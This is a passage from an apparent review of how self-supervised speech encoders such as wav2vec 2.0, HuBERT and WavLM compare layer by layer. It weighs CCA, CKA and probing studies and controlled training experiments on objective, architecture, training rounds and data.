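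The layer that best captures word meaning also differs between models. Pasad described each word by how its uses divide among 41 categories of meaning, such as "group" or "artifact", and computed CCA between these descriptions and each layer's representations. Among the Large models, which have 24 layers, the score peaked at layer 11 in wav2vec 2.0 and at layer 19 in HuBERT and WavLM. Comparing wav2vec 2.0 with HuBERT only at equal depth could therefore lead a reader to mistake a shift in depth for a difference in content. HuBERT and WavLM peak at the same layer, but they are not fully independent because their training labels come from the same source.

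### The same words at different distances

Pasad also found that two encoders can contain similar information but arrange it differently. WavLM Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base have similar CCA scores for word identity. But she also tested how well the distance between two recordings indicates whether they contain the same word. When she averaged the frames of each word into one vector, WavLM Base did best of the models and wav2vec 2.0 Base did worst.

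CCA learns a linear map to extract word information from anywhere in the vectors, whereas the distance test uses the vectors as they are. In wav2vec 2.0, differences between words evidently account for less of the distance between averaged vectors. When Pasad aligned the two recordings frame by frame before measuring the distance, the gap narrowed, and wav2vec 2.0 improved the most. She suggests that wav2vec 2.0 spreads word information over the frames in a way that is hard to recover from a plain average.

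So two encoders can satisfy claim 1 for words but fail the stricter version of claim 2, in which a rotation maps one onto the other. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* cites a general argument that if two models have a high CKA or CCA score, researchers can decode many of the same features from both, but that similar decoding doesn't guarantee similar geometry.

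Conclusions about which layers hold which information also depend on how researchers measure it. The WavLM paper judged each layer by its weight in a weighted sum of all layers. When Pasad and colleagues tested layers one at a time, the rank correlation between a layer's weight and its performance averaged only 0.66, compared with 0.90 for the CCA word score. But CCA scores can also mislead. Speech recognizers trained on layers 22 and 24 of wav2vec 2.0 Large failed to converge, even though those layers had a decent CCA phone score of about 0.6.

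### Speakers and voices

Encoders differ more in how they treat the speaker. *Phone and Speaker Spatial Organization in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Riera, Cerdeiro and colleagues, 2023) studied this in six encoders with 12 Transformer layers each, without training any classifiers. Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec take waveforms. Data2vec learns to predict the activations of a slowly updated copy of itself. Mockingjay and DeCoAR2 take spectrograms and learn to reconstruct parts hidden during training. The recordings came from TIMIT, a corpus of native English speakers, and L2Arctic, a corpus of non-native speakers. Each phone contributed one averaged vector.

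Riera and colleagues took each vector and ranked all the others by their distance from it. Their score is roughly the probability that a sound from the same class is closer than a sound from another class, so it runs from 0.5 for no grouping to 1 for perfect grouping. They computed it once with phones as the classes and once with speakers.

All six encoders grouped sounds more by phone than by speaker, and layers that grouped strongly by phone grouped weakly by speaker, and vice versa. This trade-off is almost inevitable, because if all of one person's sounds lie close together, that person's "a" can't also lie close to everyone else's. HuBERT and WavLM grouped speakers best in their first layers and phones best in their last ones. In the last layers of wav2vec 2.0, phone grouping dropped and speaker grouping increased.

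They also used CKA to compare each layer with simple acoustic measurements of vowels. The four waveform models matched pitch and the balance of high and low frequencies best in their first layers. Mockingjay and DeCoAR2 matched them as well or better in their last layers. The first two formants, the vocal tract resonances that distinguish vowels, matched best between layers 2 and 4 in HuBERT, WavLM, wav2vec 2.0 and DeCoAR2.

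Riera and colleagues conclude that encoders with the same learning task tend to represent the same kind of information regardless of architecture. Their sample can't really separate task from architecture, because the two models that reconstruct spectrograms are also the only ones that take spectrograms as input and have no convolutional front end. They also attribute HuBERT's strong phone grouping to its training on clusters of acoustic measurements, but HuBERT uses those clusters only in its first training round.

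In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM in several sizes. They averaged each utterance into one vector and trained a small network on 212,400 utterances to predict the speaker's identity and gender, the emotion, and whether pitch, tempo and energy were high, normal or low. Their test set had only 200 utterances, so an accuracy of 80 percent has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The figures below come from their validation set of 23,603 utterances.

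| Model | Speaker: best layer | Speaker: accuracy | Pitch: best layer | Tempo: best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 9 | 81.6% | 0 | 9 |
| HuBERT Base | 4 | 71.7% | 0 | 11 |
| WavLM Base | 0 | 81.8% | 0 | 10 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 5 | 94.9% | 0 | 15 |
| HuBERT Large | 3 | 95.2% | 1 | 24 |
| WavLM Large | 4 | 98.6% | 1 | 15 |

Layer 0 is the output of the convolutional layers. All 11 models have their best pitch score there or one layer above, so the Transformer adds almost nothing for pitch at this coarse level. Tempo peaks much later in every model. Results for speaker identity are less consistent across models. The three Base models peak at layers 9, 4 and 0, and HuBERT Base scores 10 points below WavLM Base, although the two are closely related. The Large models peak within two layers of each other, and their scores are much closer together. The Large models are bigger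 and were trained on far more audio, so either difference could be the reason.

Two other studies are hard to reconcile with the rise that Riera and colleagues saw in the top layers of wav2vec 2.0. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, linear probes that recognized speakers from single frames did worse on the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 than on an untrained network. Elbanna found that speaker recognition peaked at an intermediate layer in wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec and then declined. The three studies used different recordings and tests, and they also differed in averaging: one averaged over phones, one over utterances and one not at all. These differences may well explain part of the disagreement.

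### Direct scores between layers

*Speech Representation Analysis based on Inter- and Intra-Model Similarities* (El Kheir, Ali and Chowdhury, 2024) compares the Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. It scores every layer against every other, using more than 700,000 frames per layer from the training part of TIMIT.

They used three kinds of score. The strictest compares single neurons, each of which is one of the 768 or 1,024 numbers in a vector. For each neuron in one layer, it takes the highest correlation with any neuron in the other layer, then averages these correlations. A looser score measures how well a weighted sum of all the neurons in the other layer predicts each neuron. The third is CCA, in its SVCCA and projection-weighted versions.

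Single neurons matched well between adjacent layers of the same model but poorly between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. But the weighted sums and CCA showed strong similarity between the two families, especially in the lower layers. The main exception is the final layer, which differs greatly between the families at both sizes. El Kheir and colleagues conclude that the models converge to similar subspaces but not to the same individual neurons.

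The poor match between neurons is informative because each neuron had at least 768 candidates to match with. But it doesn't refute claim 3, because the features could still match in a basis other than individual neurons.

The strong linear match is harder to judge because El Kheir and colleagues published the scores as heatmaps and the 700,000 frames are far from independent. They also ran no untrained networks for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the match comes from the shared input and design. Still, the result fits the comparisons with outside measures, which also show that wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are similar in the early layers and differ in the top ones.

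The top layers can differ in simple ways that have nothing to do with speech. *Quieter Than the Room* (2026) measured how far noise and other disturbances move an encoder's average vector, using the cosine distance between the clean and disturbed versions. In the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 Large Robust, these distances were about 1,000 times smaller than in the seven HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper models. Noise may barely affect this layer, or its vectors may share a large offset that is the same for every recording and makes them all point in nearly the same direction. Subtracting the mean, as is usual, would remove such an offset.

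In *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?*, Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues (2024) compared WavLM with models built only to recognize voices. They used 5,004 recordings from VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity speech, and a version of linear CKA that corrects the bias from small batches. They repeated each WavLM vector to line up the rows, because the speaker models produce about twice as many frames per second.

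WavLM Large resembled the speaker models least in layers 13 to 22. Those layers also differed from the rest of WavLM, and Ashihara and colleagues suggest that these layers partly hold linguistic information, such as words and meaning. The speaker models' final layer resembled WavLM's early layers and layers 21 to 23, which suggests that information about the speaker reappears near the top of WavLM.

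WavLM Base+ also had a distinctive layer, around layer 11, but WavLM Base did not. Ashihara and colleagues say the two models differ only in their training data (94,000 hours for Base+, 960 for Base) and infer that the pattern appears only with enough audio. But the larger dataset also includes recordings other than audiobooks, so variety could matter as much as quantity.

For HuBERT, this study reports only task scores. In speaker recognition, HuBERT Large scored 89.4 percent and WavLM Large 92.9 percent, while the two speaker models scored 97.6 and 98.5 percent. The speech encoders were better at recognizing phones, with error rates of 4.3 percent each, compared with about 34 percent for each speaker model.

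Some studies use similarity scores only to compare layers within the same model. *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?* (Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2024) does this for the Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, using cosine similarity, CKA and neighbor overlap. In all four models, the stack divided into two blocks of similar layers. The first covered about two-thirds to three-quarters of the stack, and the second typically covered the last four or five layers.

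Researchers tested whether similar layers were redundant by deleting layers without retraining the models. The models kept 95 percent of their accuracy after losing 25 to 42 percent of their layers, provided that part of each block remained. Most models also kept more than 95 percent of their accuracy when one or two small trained layers replaced the entire Transformer stack.

This shared block structure is weak evidence that wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM have the same features, because the blocks can contain different features in each model. Dorszewski and colleagues had also fine-tuned all four models to tell apart the same 35 spoken words, and this common task may have shaped the upper block. The task is also easy, so a small replacement layer may be enough for it but not for ordinary speech.

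### Which of the six have been compared

These studies report direct scores between whole layers for only one of the 15 possible pairs of the six encoders, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. For most of the other pairs, researchers have applied the same measure to each encoder separately or tested both on the same task.

| Pair | Direct similarity score | Indirect comparison |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT | neuron correlation, regression and CCA (El Kheir and colleagues) | phones, words and speakers (Pasad and colleagues; Riera and colleagues; Chiu and colleagues) |
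| wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM | none | the same three studies; block structure (Dorszewski and colleagues) |
| HuBERT and WavLM | none | the same three studies; task scores (Ashihara and colleagues) |
| Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM | none | phones and words (Pasad) |
| MERT and wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT | none | emotion tasks (*Exploring Acoustic Similarity in Emotional Speech and Music via Self-Supervised Representations*) |
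| MERT and WavLM or Whisper | none | none |
| w2v-BERT and wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM | none | task scores for these models or close relatives |
| w2v-BERT and Whisper or MERT | none | none |

The missing comparisons for w2v-BERT and MERT matter most. If the Conformer layers of w2v-BERT matched the layers of both HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, that would be good evidence that neither the layer type nor the choice between contrastive and masked prediction training matters much. A high score between HuBERT and MERT, well above that of untrained networks, would show that some of what HuBERT learns doesn't depend on speech.

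The little evidence about MERT comes from emotion recognition. *Exploring Acoustic Similarity in Emotional Speech and Music via Self-Supervised Representations* reports that MERT behaves much like HuBERT overall. But MERT's shallow layers showed a gap between speech and music that the speech models didn't have, so MERT may resemble speech encoders least in the layers where those encoders are most like each other.

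### Why released models can't settle the cause

Several of these studies attribute the differences between encoders to the training objective. El Kheir and colleagues do so because Base and Large versions of the same family resemble each other more than they resemble the other family. This suggests that the training recipe matters more than model size, but the recipe includes more than the objective. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 also differ in where their targets come from and in how many training rounds they go through.

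Pasad and colleagues noticed this problem in 2022. In a HuBERT model from the first training round, trained on labels from simple acoustic measurements, phone information peaks at a lower layer than in the later HuBERT. Because both rounds use the same loss, Pasad and colleagues suspected that the source of the targets matters more than the form of the loss. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) tested this by training new models. *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2020) also belongs with the training experiments, and many of these papers cite it for the importance of the objective.

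With enough released models, one could try to separate the causes statistically. In *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) collected 43 models, including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper. They correlated the similarity of two speakers' average vectors with listeners' ratings of how similar the voices sounded. For the speech models, they also ran a regression on five properties: encoder or decoder, one language or several, self-supervised or supervised, hours of training data, and number of parameters.

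These properties explained about three-quarters of the variation in the models' best-layer correlation with the listeners. Decoders matched human judgment much less closely than encoders, and self-supervised models somewhat less closely than supervised ones. But the properties explained only about a fifth of the variation in how the match changed from the first layer to the last, so what produces a layer profile remains largely unexplained, even with this large collection of models.

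The models in such a regression aren't independent either. Eight of the 43 entries are different codebooks of one speech generator, VALL-E X, and several others are different sizes of the same model. The decoder variable may also partly reflect the task, since models such as VALL-E X and Qwen3-TTS generate speech.

Released models that were further trained from other models provide better evidence. Kishi and colleagues found that the deeper layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 matched human judgments of voices less well after the models were fine-tuned for speech recognition. A WavLM model adapted to recognize speakers had a much flatter curve across layers than the original. In Pasad's thesis, VG-HuBERT, which starts from HuBERT's weights and then learns to match speech with images, lost much of its phone information in the final layers. In each case the network stays largely the same and the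 new training mainly changes the upper layers, which suggests that the training objective plays a role. But the new training usually uses new data too, and a model that starts from HuBERT's weights may not learn the same features as one trained from scratch.

Ashihara and colleagues came closest to changing only one thing, the training objective. Their two speaker models used the same network and audio, but one was trained with speaker labels and the other without them. CKA between the two was relatively low except in the first and last layers. This suggests that different objectives can lead to different intermediate layers even when the final result is similar. They didn't retrain either model from a new random initialization, so the low scores could partly reflect ordinary variation between runs.

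Nearly every comparison of released encoders lacks a seed baseline, because laboratories usually publish only one set of weights for each recipe. Without a measure of how similar two runs of the same recipe are, researchers can't tell whether a moderate score between two encoders reflects a difference between the recipes or only the normal variation between runs.

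## Controlled training experiments: objective, architecture, training rounds and data

Released encoders differ in several ways at once, so some researchers train new ones that differ in a single factor. Training is expensive, so these models are fairly small, and several of the experiments have only one run per recipe.

Two of the experiments seem to contradict each other. Chung, Belinkov and Glass (*Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations*) concluded that the training objective affects an encoder's representations more than its architecture does. Huo and Dunbar (*Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*) concluded that the objective explains almost none of the difference between HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

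### Nine models with different objectives and designs

Chung, Belinkov and Glass used three objectives. In autoregressive predictive coding (APC), the network reads the past frames of a spectrogram and predicts the values of a later frame. In masked predictive coding (MPC), parts of the spectrogram are hidden, and the network fills them in from the context on both sides. The loss for both APC and MPC is the absolute difference between predicted and true values. In contrastive predictive coding (CPC), the network also reads past frames but only has to tell the true future frame from false ones.

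All nine models take log-mel spectrograms as input and were trained for 10 passes through the 960 hours of LibriSpeech. The Transformers and the recurrent networks, which read the frames in order and carry a running state, each have three layers.

| Objective | Recurrent network | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| APC | past only; both directions | past only; both directions | — |
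| MPC | both directions | both directions | — |
| CPC, false frames from any speaker | past only | — | — |
| CPC, false frames from the same utterance | past only | — | one model |

The study compared the models' outputs using linear CKA and SVCCA, on the Wall Street Journal corpus of read news and on TIMIT. By both measures and on both corpora, two models with the same objective were always more alike than two with different objectives. For example, the recurrent APC model that reads only the past was closer to the APC Transformers than to the CPC models with the same layers and direction. APC and MPC, which both predict spectrogram values, were closer to each other than to CPC.

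Adding future context changed an APC model more than replacing its recurrent layers with a Transformer did. It also brought the model closer to MPC, which always has future context.

In CPC, too, the source of the false frames mattered more than the type of layer. It also strongly affected what the model learned about speakers. A linear classifier choosing among 259 speakers was wrong 8.6 percent of the time when the false frames came from any speaker, and 40.6 percent when they came from the same utterance. As in wav2vec 2.0, a voice that all the candidates share doesn't help the model pick the right one. Phone recognition errors differed much less, at 34.9 and 32.8 percent respectively.

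The grid has no CPC Transformer, and MPC can't work with past context alone. The bidirectional APC models are two separate one-way models with their outputs joined. Some of these limitations are unavoidable. *From Objectives to Applications* (2026), a review of self-supervised audio models, describes the objective as a main influence on the representation that also determines what the architecture has to do. Some objectives need a network that updates a running state, while others need one that can infer the whole from scattered visible parts.

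The experiment also lacks untrained networks and repeated runs for comparison. I expect untrained networks of the same design to resemble each other, but that would make architecture look more important, so it can't easily explain why the objective appeared to matter most. The result is therefore fairly convincing for these small networks. It doesn't cover differences in depth, width or input, or the Conformer layers that w2v-BERT uses.

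### HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0's loss

The losses of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 differ mainly in the wrong answers that the model must distinguish from the correct one, and are much more alike than those of APC and CPC. Huo and Dunbar therefore built a contrastive HuBERT, which keeps HuBERT's fixed pseudo-labels but draws wrong answers from the same utterance, as wav2vec 2.0 does.

They trained both versions for two rounds and made the pseudo-labels the same way as for the original HuBERT. Each of the four models had 12 Transformer layers and was trained on LibriSpeech for 250,000 updates.

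A second-round model also depends on the training that went into its labels, so it might do better because of the extra computation. To check this, Huo and Dunbar trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for 500,000 updates. They also added a third-round HuBERT model and an untrained HuBERT model. Following Pasad and colleagues, they computed projection-weighted CCA between each layer and phoneme, word and speaker identity.

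| Model | Phonemes | Words | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, either loss | falls steeply after layer 9 | peaks at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7, then falls to near its starting level | highest in the final layers |
| wav2vec 2.0, 500,000 updates | like the first round | like the first round | like the first round |
| Second round, either loss | no steep fall | peaks at about 0.66 in layer 9, then falls much less | drops in the final layers |
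| Third round, HuBERT's loss | like the second round | higher peak, and higher in the final layers | drops further |

Changing the loss had no comparable effect. The second-round contrastive model resembled an ordinary HuBERT, and the first-round HuBERT resembled wav2vec 2.0. Much of the upper-layer difference between the released encoders therefore probably comes from HuBERT's second training round.

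Huo and Dunbar think that the middle layers build abstractions and the last layers turn these into whatever the targets require. First-round labels describe acoustics, so the last layers have to discard some of the middle layers' information about words. Second-round labels come from a middle layer, so the last layers can keep more of that information.

However, the design favors Huo and Dunbar's conclusion because both second-round models learned from labels made by the ordinary HuBERT. If a contrastive first round produces slightly different vectors, its clusters might differ too, and the difference could grow from round to round. The experiment rules out a large direct effect of the loss but not this indirect one. Huo and Dunbar limit their conclusion to masked models of this type and to the three kinds of labels they tested.

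There is also a theoretical reason to expect a small effect. Yeh, Bell and Tang (2026), in *Learning Speech Representations with Variational Predictive Coding*, derive both losses from the same principle, in which an encoder sends a message z about the visible frames that a decoder uses to reconstruct the hidden ones. For HuBERT, the loss at a hidden frame i becomes, up to a constant,

−log p(zᵢ | visible frames) + ½‖xᵢ − v(zᵢ)‖²

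where xᵢ holds the frame's acoustic measurements, zᵢ is the number of the nearest cluster and v(zᵢ) is the center of that cluster. HuBERT first minimizes the second term by running k-means, and then the first term by training the network. A second round replaces xᵢ with a vector from inside the first model, which changes what the cluster numbers stand for. wav2vec 2.0 fits the same framework, but its targets come from its convolutional layers and quantizer. In this derivation, switching to a contrastive loss changes how the network is scored on a target, whereas a new round changes the target itself.

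### Six Dutch models over the course of training

de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, compared wav2vec 2.0, first-round HuBERT and second-round HuBERT in another language. They trained two models of each kind from different random starting values, on 831 hours of Dutch conversations, news and read speech. As a control, they used a wav2vec 2.0 model that another group had trained on 900 hours of non-speech sounds.

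The analysis covers nine kinds of structure: acoustics, phones, syllable forms, syllable types, word forms, homophones, word meaning, parts of speech and syntax. For phones, syllables, word forms and parts of speech, it measures how well examples of the same category cluster after a linear projection. For acoustics and meaning, it tests whether distances between the encoder's vectors correlate with distances between acoustic measurements or text-based word vectors. For homophones, it tests whether two recordings of one word are closer to each other than to a different word that sounds the same. The syntax test learns a projection in which distances between words should match the links in a parse of the sentence.

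At 100,000 training steps, wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT had similar profiles across layers. Scores for acoustics, phones and syllables peaked one after another in the earlier layers, while word-level and syntactic information was mostly in layer 7. Second-round HuBERT kept information about phones, syllables and word forms in its final layers, but its scores for meaning and syntax peaked earlier and fell at the end.

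Second-round HuBERT also had a higher peak than first-round HuBERT on every linguistic test. This is surprising for parts of speech and syntax, because the layer that supplied the second round's labels did no better on these tests than the non-speech control. The second model must have learned more about grammar than its labels could directly provide.

Wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT learned in a similar order, with acoustics first, then phones, syllables and words, and finally parts of speech and syntax. In second-round HuBERT, these developed more in parallel. In one wav2vec 2.0 model, most linguistic scores passed the non-speech control after about 10,000 steps, parts of speech after about 25,000 and syntax after about 50,000. Training wav2vec 2.0 for another 100,000 steps barely changed the scores, except for syntax, so longer training alone doesn't make it resemble HuBERT.

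The two runs of each recipe had very similar layer profiles and learning curves, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference between the first and second rounds. But runs with similar curves can still produce different vectors, and de Heer Kloots and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of vectors between runs. All the test recordings came from one man reading audiobooks. This keeps differences between speakers from distorting the results, but it means the study can't be used to check Huo and Dunbar's finding that speaker information declines from round to round.

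### What a new training round changes

A second round of HuBERT training changes at least three things. The labels come from learned vectors instead of acoustic measurements, the number of label clusters rises from 100 to 500, and the network starts again from random values. Huo and Dunbar's third round keeps 500 clusters and still improves the word scores, so the number of clusters can't fully explain the gains from additional rounds.

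In *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller change in the labels. They used S-JEPA, the model from Ioannides and colleagues that learns probabilities over clusters instead of single labels. For example, if a frame's target was 70 percent cluster 12, 20 percent cluster 40 and 10 percent cluster 7, they kept cluster 12 at 70 percent but gave the 20 and 10 percent to random other clusters. The altered targets have the same most likely cluster and the same uncertainty, but they no longer show which other sounds the frame resembles.

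He and colleagues trained three pairs of models on 20 hours of LibriSpeech. Both models in a pair had the same starting values, data order and masks. The models trained on the original targets recognized phones better than those trained on altered targets, by 1.55, 0.12 and 1.07 percentage points. They also retained more information about rapid changes in the spectrum. Altering the targets for only some of the frames tended to produce scores between those of the original and fully altered targets.

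These effects are small, and in one pair the phone difference is close to zero. But the experiment changes only the content of the targets, so it supports the idea that label content itself matters. He and colleagues then continued training one pair, with each model generating its own targets as normal. After another 100,000 updates, the phone gap was still 1.77 points, while the gap in spectral information had shrunk from 0.026 to 0.005 of the variance explained. So early targets can leave a lasting difference, at least in this pair.

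S-JEPA also shows that refinement doesn't require a restart. Ioannides and colleagues first train on clusters of acoustic measurements, then on clusters of the encoder's own vectors, which they update continuously in the same run. Partway through, they switch the source of the labels from the third of the six layers to the fifth. S-JEPA nearly matches HuBERT Base at emotion recognition, with 64.8 percent accuracy against 64.9, but its word error rate is 12.1 percent against 6.4. S-JEPA has about half as many parameters and trained on about 83,000 hours of audio, so this comparison can't show whether the restart helps HuBERT.

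Huo and Dunbar suggest that wav2vec 2.0 may suffer from having to learn its targets while predicting them. *Enhancing BEST-RQ Pseudo-Label Quality through Online Refinement for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) tries to avoid this problem in BEST-RQ, which normally takes its labels from a fixed random projection. Vectors inside the network change too quickly during training to cluster directly, but the similarities between frames are more stable, so the paper's method adjusts the codebook to reproduce those similarities.

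Some evidence from released models fits the same explanation. *InsideSSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) measured how spread out each layer's vectors are, how sharply they turn from frame to frame, and how well they withstand noise and other disturbances. HuBERT and WavLM had very similar profiles. In both wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec, layers near the top were much more sensitive to disturbances than earlier layers. These two encoders have different losses, but both use targets that change during training, whereas HuBERT and WavLM use labels that are fixed within a round. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda caution that quantization, output layers or details of optimization could also explain the difference.

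### Whether the results conflict

The apparent contradiction comes mostly from two uses of the word "objective". Chung, Belinkov and Glass compared networks that predict spectrogram values with networks that only have to recognize the true frame. Huo and Dunbar kept the labels the same and changed the set of wrong answers. If the objective includes the prediction target, a new training round changes the objective too. By that definition, both experiments suggest that the target has a large effect.

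But the choice of wrong answers mattered a great deal in CPC and hardly at all in HuBERT, even for speaker information. I think this is because the targets carry different amounts of information about the speaker. A future frame contains the speaker's voice, so a CPC model can rule out frames from other people by voice alone. HuBERT's first labels come from acoustic measurements that leave out much of what distinguishes speakers, and its later labels build on those. Knowing the voice would help little in choosing between such labels, wherever the wrong ones came from.

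The experiments also measured different things. Chung, Belinkov and Glass scored the similarity between models directly, while Huo and Dunbar compared each model with labels. Results from the earlier study show how much this can matter:

| Recurrent model | Phone error | Speaker error |
|---|---|---|
| APC, past only | 33.2% | 8.6% |
| MPC, both directions | 33.0% | 8.9% |
| CPC, false frames from any speaker | 34.9% | 8.6% |

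The three models are nearly equivalent on these errors, but CKA and SVCCA separated them by training objective. Claim 1, that the same information is available, therefore holds for these models much better than claim 2, that they arrange sounds alike. Similarly, HuBERT and its contrastive version could have matching CCA profiles but different geometries.

So both conclusions can be true, and neither establishes whether the choice between contrastive and predictive loss changes the geometry of a HuBERT-like model. Huo and Dunbar have published their checkpoints, so this could be tested fairly easily by computing CKA between the contrastive and predictive versions at each layer, although a seed baseline would require retraining some of the models.

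### Conformers and Transformers

The strongest recent claim for the influence of architecture comes from a study of released models. Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026), in *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*, trained linear probes on every layer of 17 Transformers and 7 Conformers. Phoneme information peaked at 21 percent of the network's depth in Conformers and 49 percent in Transformers, and gender and accent information also peaked earlier in Conformers. They conclude that architecture sets the basic profile and the objective then modifies it.

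Their statistical model controls for the number of parameters but not for the objective or the training data. This is a serious problem, because 12 of the 17 Transformers are versions of Whisper. Averaging their per-model results separately for Whisper gives a different picture:

| Group | Phonemes | Gender | Accent | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Conformers | 21% | 16% | 35% | 70% |
| 12 Whisper models | 57% | 34% | 67% | 55% |
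| 4 self-supervised Transformers (wav2vec 2.0, WavLM and two HuBERTs) | 17% | 12% | 36% | 58% |

The self-supervised Transformers peak about as early as the Conformers on phonemes, gender and accent. Roll and colleagues say that the Transformers other than Whisper still process information late. For phonemes, this holds only if we include the remaining model, Phi-4-multimodal, which peaks at 90 percent.

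The closest match in Roll and colleagues' collection is between wav2vec 2.0 Large, a Transformer, and a Conformer version of wav2vec 2.0. Phonemes peak at 1 percent of the depth in the Transformer and 6 percent in the Conformer, and gender peaks at 9 and 19 percent, respectively. Both differences contradict the proposed pattern. But duration peaks much later in the Conformer, at 76 percent compared with 42 percent, as Roll and colleagues would predict.

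The phoneme results also need some caution because the peak for HuBERT Large falls before the first Transformer layer, whereas several studies using other methods found phone information strongest in HuBERT's upper layers.

Most of the Conformers are speech recognizers, like Whisper, so architecture could still explain why they differ from it. But Whisper also differs in its training data, its mix of transcription and translation, and its fixed 30-second input. We can't separate these causes using twelve models that share one recipe. For now, I don't think the study shows that Conformer layers lead to different features.

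### Amount, language and type of audio

Chung, Belinkov and Glass also retrained four of their models on more audio, from Libri-Light, and compared each with its original 960-hour version. These are the linear CKA scores:

| Model | About 2,000 hours | About 4,000 hours | About 6,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| APC | 0.957 | 0.935 | 0.923 |
| MPC | 0.940 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| CPC, any speaker | 0.911 | 0.883 | 0.837 |
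| CPC, same utterance | 0.920 | 0.896 | 0.861 |

Some of the difference from 1 may be ordinary variation between runs, since there is no seed baseline. But such variation should be about the same for every amount of audio, so it doesn't explain why the scores keep falling. All models made the same number of passes over their data, so more audio also meant more updates, and either could be the cause. CPC changed the most. In the version with false frames from the same utterance, phone errors fell from 32.8 to 28.1 percent with more audio, but speaker errors, which the objective doesn't reward the model for reducing, stayed at about 40 percent.

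The Dutch study compares its wav2vec 2.0 models with a non-speech control that has the same design and objective and a similar amount of training. The Dutch models represented all the levels of linguistic structure better, so neither the design nor the contrastive task is enough to produce this structure without speech. However, the control came from another group, and small differences in its training may have contributed to the gap.

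In *Neural Representations, Natural Connections*, Arias-Vergara, Hauer and colleagues (2026) tested 15 encoders on animal sounds. They froze the encoders and trained simple classifiers to identify individual hyraxes, zebra finches, little owls and marmosets. For every species except the owls, they also classified call type. They scored these seven tests by average recall, which is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over all classes.

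To test the effect of languages, they compared HuBERT with mHuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 with XLS-R. Each pair has the same architecture, but one encoder was trained on English and the other on many languages. In 14 comparisons, the scores differed by at most 0.040. Three differences were statistically significant, and all three favored the multilingual encoder. The pairs weren't matched for hours of audio or number of training rounds, so even these small gains may not come from the languages. Roll and colleagues found no significant difference in peak depth between English-only and multilingual versions of Whisper, though they had only four such pairs.

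To test the effect of the training audio, Arias-Vergara and colleagues compared BEATs, a general audio encoder, with two AVES2 encoders with the same underlying network. One AVES2 encoder was trained on animal sounds and the other on a broader mix. Their scores differed from those of BEATs by at most 0.031. Five of the 14 differences were significant, and BEATs did better in four of those five. AVES-bio, an older encoder based on HuBERT but trained on animal sounds, scored within 0.05 of HuBERT Base on all seven tests.

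These results suggest that encoders can learn equally useful features for animal calls from quite different sounds. But equal scores support only claim 1, and the tests can show only limited differences between encoders. HuBERT Base beat plain spectral measurements by only 0.025 to 0.142, so a gap of 0.04 isn't always small by comparison.

The study also found that the depth of the best layers for identifying individuals varied with the type of input. These layers lay at 15 to 51 percent of the depth in encoders that take waveforms, and at 64 to 88 percent in BEATs and AVES2, which split a spectrogram into patches. AVES-bio, which takes waveforms, showed the same pattern as the speech encoders, although it was trained on animal sounds. Arias-Vergara and colleagues note that the type of input coincides with the model family, so they can't attribute the difference to the input itself.

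Taken together, the experiments cover some factors much better than others:

| Factor | Experiment | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting values or recognizing frames | Chung, Belinkov and Glass | models with the same objective are more alike | larger networks; repeated runs |
| Contrastive or predictive loss, same labels | Huo and Dunbar | little effect on phoneme, word and speaker profiles | direct similarity between the models |
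| Training round | Huo and Dunbar; de Heer Kloots and colleagues | more word and phone information in the upper layers | separate effects of new labels and restarting |
| Content of the labels | He and colleagues | small effects on phones and acoustics | larger models and more audio |
| Recurrent, Transformer or convolutional layers | Chung, Belinkov and Glass | less effect than objective or direction | deeper networks |
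| Conformer or Transformer | Roll and colleagues, released models | differences mostly between Conformers and Whisper | both designs with the same objective and data |
| Spectrogram or waveform input | Arias-Vergara and colleagues, released models | best layers lie deeper with spectrogram patches | both inputs within one model family |
| Supervised or self-supervised, same audio | the two speaker models of Ashihara and colleagues | low CKA except in the first and last layers | transcripts against self-supervision; repeated runs |
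| Amount of audio | Chung, Belinkov and Glass | CKA with the original falls as hours increase | more audio without more updates |
| Speech or other sounds | de Heer Kloots and colleagues; Arias-Vergara and colleagues | large effect on linguistic structure, little on animal tasks | direct similarity between the models |
| One language or many | Arias-Vergara and colleagues | differences of at most 0.040 on animal tasks | equal hours and rounds; tests on speech |

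## Matching individual features with sparse autoencoders

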